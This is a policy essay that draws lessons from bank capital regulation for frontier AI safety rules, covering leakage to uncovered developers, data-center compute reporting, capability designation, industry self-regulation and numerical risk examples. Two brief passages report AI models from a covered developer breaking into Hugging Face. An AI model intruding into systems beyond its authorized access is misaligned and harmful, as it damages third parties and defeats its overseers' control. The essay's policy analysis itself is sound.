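The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, even if a private company supplies them. A system built only for a defense ministry is therefore exempt, but a developer that sells a model to the public keeps its duties for that model when an army also buys it.

SB 53 covers developers because of their computation and revenue, so a company does not leave the perimeter simply by taking on military customers.

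A military model can be at least as dangerous as a civilian one, because the customer may want the abilities that a civilian rule would restrict. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder for outsiders to find. A defense ministry may supervise its suppliers strictly, but other governments cannot easily check. This would presumably weaken an international minimum standard, since each government might suspect the others of using the military exemption for their most dangerous work. There is no comparable reason to think that developers are taking on military work to escape civilian safety rules.

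Governments have made rules lighter for themselves in both AI and banking, where the 1988 Accord gave the debts of OECD governments a zero risk weight. A less close parallel is a government that departs from an international minimum in its own rules, as the EU did when it exempted many derivatives contracts.

### What a study of AI leakage would need

GovAI's data show when companies delayed products, but not which models customers used instead. The British bank studies could answer the equivalent question because the regulator had changed requirements bank by bank. A comparable AI study would need a safety requirement that became stricter for some developers but not others. It would also need records such as these, from before and after the change:

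| Data | What they would help to show |
|---|---|
| Location and computation of each training run | Whether training moved abroad |
| Dates when internal use began and when each country got access | Whether developers kept models inside for longer or withheld them |
| Customers' use of covered and uncovered models | Whether business moved to rivals |
| Results of the same safety tests on both groups of models | Whether risk moved along with the business |

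Suppose a new rule reduced covered developers' sales by $300 million and increased uncovered developers' sales by $90 million. Leakage would be 30% of the lost business, close to the one third that foreign branches offset in Britain. But if each dollar of sales carried twice as much risk at the uncovered developers, the risk they added would equal 60% of the risk removed, so measuring only sales would understate the leakage of risk.

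The small number of frontier developers also makes it hard to measure the effect of an AI law. The law might change only once, for five companies, so researchers would have to compare individual models or customers. They could not easily separate the law's effect from that of a new product released in the same month.

Some of the necessary information may soon exist. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) proposes that developers report the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of their internal models, either publicly or privately to regulators. The summaries that SB 53 requires are confidential and do not include the underlying test data, so researchers would need regulators to collect more detail and give them access.

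## Which banking remedies would carry over to AI, and where the comparison fails

Most remedies for the leakage of risk from banks could be adapted to AI. Controlling computing power is the most promising, because advanced chips are scarcer and easier to count than credit. But bank capital absorbs losses after they occur, whereas minimum AI safety rules have to prevent the worst accidents. One developer outside the rules could therefore do harm far out of proportion to its market share.

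| Banking remedy | AI form | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a conduit on the balance sheet of the bank behind it | Making a company answer for a developer it funds or directs | Independent developers |
| Reciprocity | Letting only compliant developers or countries sell in a market | Models that people download for free |
| Oversight of banks' loans to nonbanks | Duties on data centers and chip suppliers | Small training runs |
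| Designation of a risky nonbank | Power to cover a developer whose model has dangerous abilities | Models the regulator has not tested |

### Companies behind an uncovered developer

Lawmakers could apply the accounting test for conduits to AI. The test depends on whether a company directs a vehicle's activities and has a large financial stake in it. Suppose a covered company pays for $3 billion of a startup's computing, owns 30% of its shares and has the sole right to sell its models. That relationship doesn't count under California's law unless the company controls the startup. It might count under the accounting test if the company also decides which models the startup trains.

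US export rules already take a customer's ownership into account. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts the supply of computing power to Chinese companies, including any customer whose ultimate parent is in China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, suggests a broader power to cover newcomers “plainly structured to evade the rules”.

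Neither approach would reach a truly independent developer. Open-weight models are a harder case, because covered developers would probably stop publishing weights if they were held responsible for every modified copy.

### Market access and two kinds of reciprocity

A country can set conditions for any AI product sold there, but it cannot easily inspect how a foreign developer trained the model. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes an international organization that would certify countries instead of companies, checking that each had adopted minimum standards and could enforce them. Members would refuse products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

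In aviation, a UN agency audits how well each country oversees its airlines, and the United States can bar the airlines of a country that falls short. The Basel Committee's peer assessments, by contrast, cover only the text of national rules and carry no penalty.

Trager and colleagues would also consider making enforcement a condition of certification, so that a country that kept trading freely with outsiders would lose its own access. This discourages free riding, but they warn that it could unravel if a major market left. Suppose a country earns $10 billion a year from selling AI to members and would save $4 billion by ignoring the standards. It does better to stay in, but if a market that buys 70% of those exports leaves, only $3 billion is at stake and the country does better to leave too. Border controls are also harder to enforce on software than on airplanes.

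Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes an arrangement it also calls reciprocity, in which an American body would verify frontier models and other governments would automatically accept its verdict. Thomas likewise wants each country to test its own companies' models and recognize other countries' approvals in the long run.

Google's plan is close to the opposite of reciprocity in banking. Under Basel III, a foreign bank must meet the countercyclical buffer of the country where it lends. Under Google's plan, a country would accept the judgment of the developer's home regulator, much as Britain did with foreign bank branches before 2008. That is safe only if the home regulator is at least as strict as the country's own. A Lawfare podcast also raises the possibility that American allies won't want an American, industry-funded body to set international standards.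 Certifying countries first, as Trager and colleagues suggest, would make mutual recognition much safer.

### Suppliers of computing power

Supervisors can learn about nonbanks and restrain them through the banks that lend to them. Data centers could play a similar role in AI. Scholefield and colleagues quote a description of computing power as “detectable, excludable, and quantifiable”, meaning that officials can find it, withhold it and count it. Credit is much harder to control, because any fund with money can make a loan, while very few companies can make an advanced chip.

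Trager and colleagues would license data centers with more than about 1,000 such chips. Operators would have to account for the chips they bought, report customers that trained frontier models and turn away unlicensed developers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) breaks the job into tasks such as verifying who customers are, classifying the work they run and adding up the computation they use.

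The November export rule shows what such a duty could look like, although its purpose is to restrict China rather than to make AI safer. Suppliers need a license for a data center anywhere in the world if it provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China or certain other countries. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of a measure called aggregate TPP. The text of the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), requires data centers to investigate who owns their customers and threatens trade penalties against countries that tolerate evasion.

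An Nvidia H100, a chip introduced in 2022, counts as about 15,800 units, so roughly 760 of them would reach the limit. Running at 40% of their top speed, these chips would need about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law. A data center training a frontier model would easily exceed a limit this low.

It would still miss some cases. If removing an open-weight model's safeguards took 10²³ operations, 100 H100s could do it in about a month. A developer could also split a larger run among several data centers, keeping each below the limit, and regulators would notice only if they compared the data centers' reports.

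Voluntary reporting would be weaker than mandatory reporting. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026) describes a bill introduced in June 2026 that would let cloud companies choose whether to report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. A company that reported its customers might lose them to one that did not, which is the problem a common minimum is meant to solve.

Thomas would also fund regulation through a levy on computing providers. If five covered developers alone funded a regulator that cost $500 million a year, they would pay an average of $100 million each, while their uncovered rivals would pay nothing. With a levy, every developer that used American data centers would contribute. The levy would not cover the cost of delayed releases, which could be much larger.

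### Designation by capability

A court overturned MetLife's designation partly because American regulators had not assessed how likely the company was to fail. An AI regulator could instead base designation on tests of what a model can do. Google would use 10²⁶ training operations as a temporary threshold, then replace it with a test of whether a model gives meaningful help with cyberattacks or expert-level help with weapons such as biological ones. This test could cover an efficient newcomer whose training never reached the compute threshold.

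To test a model's capabilities, the regulator would still have to know that the model existed and get access to it. The test also comes after training, so if the developer has already published the weights, designation comes too late to contain the model. Capability tests would therefore work best alongside reports from data centers, which could alert the regulator to a large training run before it finished.

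The power to withdraw certification needs limits. The Cato Institute warns that it could let a regulator decide whether a company may sell its product at all. The US government has already come close to that without a formal procedure. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable its Fable 5 model, then lifted them after informal negotiations, Thomas reports. The episode showed that a government can act quickly against a single model, but it gave other developers little idea of the standard they had to meet.

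### Self-regulation on the model of finance

The most detailed proposal borrowed from finance concerns who should write the rules. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, uses the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as a model. FINRA is a private body that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms, which must belong to it and fund it. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. An AI version would have perhaps a dozen members.

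The idea spread quickly. Google adopted a version in June, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published another in July. Bloomberg then reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, think such a body could be reasonable, but that choosing its form “was never the hard part” compared with deciding what counts as safe enough.

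Thomas argues that mandatory membership would end the race to cut safety, since every developer would face the same standard, but this is true only among members. For outsiders, Thomas proposes in the July article to bar cloud companies and resellers from offering foreign models that have not passed the same tests. A public registry would list approved open-weight models, and companies using them would have to swear that they had not weakened the safeguards.

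Thomas concedes that determined individuals could still get around these rules, but expects the rules to cover most business use. This would reduce everyday harms considerably. It would help less against terrorism or cyberattacks, where regulators are worried about determined individuals.

FINRA is also an imperfect precedent for a minimum safety standard. Governments did not leave the minimum for bank capital to an industry body, and a dozen powerful AI companies could easily dominate such a body. Thomas's main safeguard is a board with a majority of independent members, but industry representatives would have to approve those members, which would give the companies some power to keep out their toughest critics.

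*How a Small Swiss City Could Help Regulators* (Bennett, 2026) draws a more modest lesson for online safety from the Basel Committee. Bennett, a former official at Britain's communications regulator, argues that regulators with different laws could still agree on how to assess companies and share what they learn, so that a company could not play one regulator off against another. AI regulators could begin doing this without a treaty. For example, the European AI Office and California both took up OpenAI's July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

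### Paying for losses and preventing them

A government could require AI developers to hold capital as banks do, but the capital would pay for little of the damage from a large enough disaster. If a developer held $20 billion of capital and its model caused $1 trillion of damage, the capital would cover 2% of it.

It would also do little to make the developer careful. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but the owners can lose at most $20 billion, so their expected loss is only $200 million a year. They would reject a precaution that cost $1 billion a year even if it removed the danger completely. Thomas makes the same objection to relying on lawsuits, and notes that private insurers cover nuclear plants for only $500 million. Money also cannot compensate people who have died.

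Still, besides ensuring there is money to cover losses, capital rules can make a risk expensive before anything goes wrong. If equity costs 5 percentage points more than debt, requiring an extra $20 billion of equity for a dangerous model would cost its developer $1 billion a year. The developer would then have reason to take the $1 billion precaution if that removed the extra requirement. But the regulator would need a reliable way to tell the dangerous model from the safe one.

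### The lack of a unit

A bank's capital is a figure in its audited accounts, but AI safety has no comparable figure. Google concedes that agreed benchmarks do not yet exist, and in the meantime proposes annual audits of whether developers follow their own safety procedures. A developer with weak procedures could pass such an audit by following them.

Bank capital is less exact than it looks, however. The Basel Committee chose 8% without calculating how much banks might lose, and banks later assigned very different risks to the same borrowers. A useful minimum standard for AI could similarly begin with things regulators can count. Thomas suggests minimum testing periods and a minimum share of revenue to be spent on safety. Outside experts could also test security by trying to steal a model's weights before its release.

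These measures would impose some of the same costs on every covered developer, which is enough to reduce competition over those costs. They would be much weaker as evidence of safety, because a developer could meet a spending rule by relabeling ordinary engineering, and three months of poor testing might find fewer problems than two weeks of good testing. Counting chips also shows how large a training run is, much as total assets show how large a bank is, but not how much protection is in place.

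### What developers would get in return

Banks accept regulation partly because they receive deposit insurance and can borrow from the central bank in an emergency. Lenders outside bank regulation usually get neither. AI developers are offered no comparable benefits in exchange for being regulated, so a developer covered by safety rules would have less reason than a bank to stay covered.

Thomas suggests that governments could offer benefits such as letting members cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law, and could buy only from compliant developers. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, a newsletter article, describes a US review program in which the government helps choose the "trusted partners" that get early access to a model. This makes taking part commercially attractive, though a developer can still decline.

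Access to a large market would probably matter more than any of these. Japanese banks accepted the Basel minimum in 1988 partly because they needed to do business in New York and London, and an AI company with many American customers would be in a similar position. A developer that gives its model away would not depend on customers in this way, so controlling its access to chips is likely to be more effective.

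### Years of negotiation and months between models

The Basel Committee needed 14 years to reach its first capital standard, although its members had seen several banking crises and broadly agreed on what they wanted to prevent. Governments do not yet agree on which AI disasters are likely. A Basel-style standard written now could easily be weak, so governments may first have to agree on the dangers.

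The standard might also be out of date by the time governments agreed on it. Eighteen months passed between the US and British proposal of January 1987 and the final Accord. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, the computation needed to reach a given ability falls to about a fifth over eighteen months.

A treaty could avoid some of this delay by specifying who sets the standards and leaving the tests to technical staff. Trager and colleagues hoped that governments could agree on such a structure within six months of a summit, but more than three years later no such organization exists. Updating rules within one country should be easier. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* argues that an industry-funded body could revise its tests faster than an ordinary agency.

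The advantage may be smaller than supporters expect. In April, Thomas wanted minor changes to take effect immediately, with the government able to reverse them later. By July, Thomas had concluded that under the US Constitution, the government must approve each of the body's rules before it takes effect. Approval could still come within weeks, but only if the supervising agency had enough experts to review each change.

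### When one developer can do the damage

Bank capital rules reduced overall risk if they removed more risk from the firms they covered than they added elsewhere. The same comparison works for everyday AI harms such as fraud or faulty advice, which grow roughly in proportion to use, but it can mislead when a single model could cause a catastrophe.

Suppose five covered developers make 95% of sales and one uncovered developer makes the other 5%. Everyday harm costs the public $1.00 per $100 of sales at the covered developers and $2.00 at the uncovered one. Each covered developer also has a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, and the uncovered developer has a 2% chance. A safety floor then cuts both the everyday harm per $100 of sales and the chance of catastrophe by 40% at each covered developer, but the uncovered developer's share of sales doubles to 10%.

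| Invented example | Before the floor | After the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday harm per $100 of all sales | $1.05 | $0.74 |
| Yearly chance of at least one catastrophe, if the uncovered developer's risk stays at 2% | 6.8% | 4.9% |
| The same, if the uncovered developer's risk rises to 5% | 6.8% | 7.8% |

The last row assumes that the uncovered developer spends its new income on a larger and more dangerous model. If the six developers' risks are independent, the chance that all of them avoid a catastrophe is then 0.994⁵ × 0.95, or 92.2%. Everyday harm falls by almost a third, but a catastrophe becomes more likely. The floor reduces the chance of catastrophe only if the uncovered developer's risk stays below about 4%.

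Deliberate misuse depends even more on the worst developer, because an attacker needs only one model and will choose the least protected one that can do the job. Once a model outside the rules is capable enough, better safeguards on the other five may not help at all.

Banking has a similar problem, since the failure of one large bank can damage the whole system. The most dangerous AI developer may also be one that the rules already cover. New abilities tend to appear first at the largest companies, and the models that broke into Hugging Face came from a developer that California's law covers. A common minimum could therefore remove the greatest danger for as long as uncovered developers remain well behind.

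The example also suggests that further effort would do more good at the uncovered developer than at the covered ones. Halving the remaining risk at all five covered developers would lower the chance of a catastrophe from the 7.8% in the last row to 6.4%. Halving the risk at the single uncovered developer instead, perhaps by limiting its access to chips, would lower it to 5.4%.
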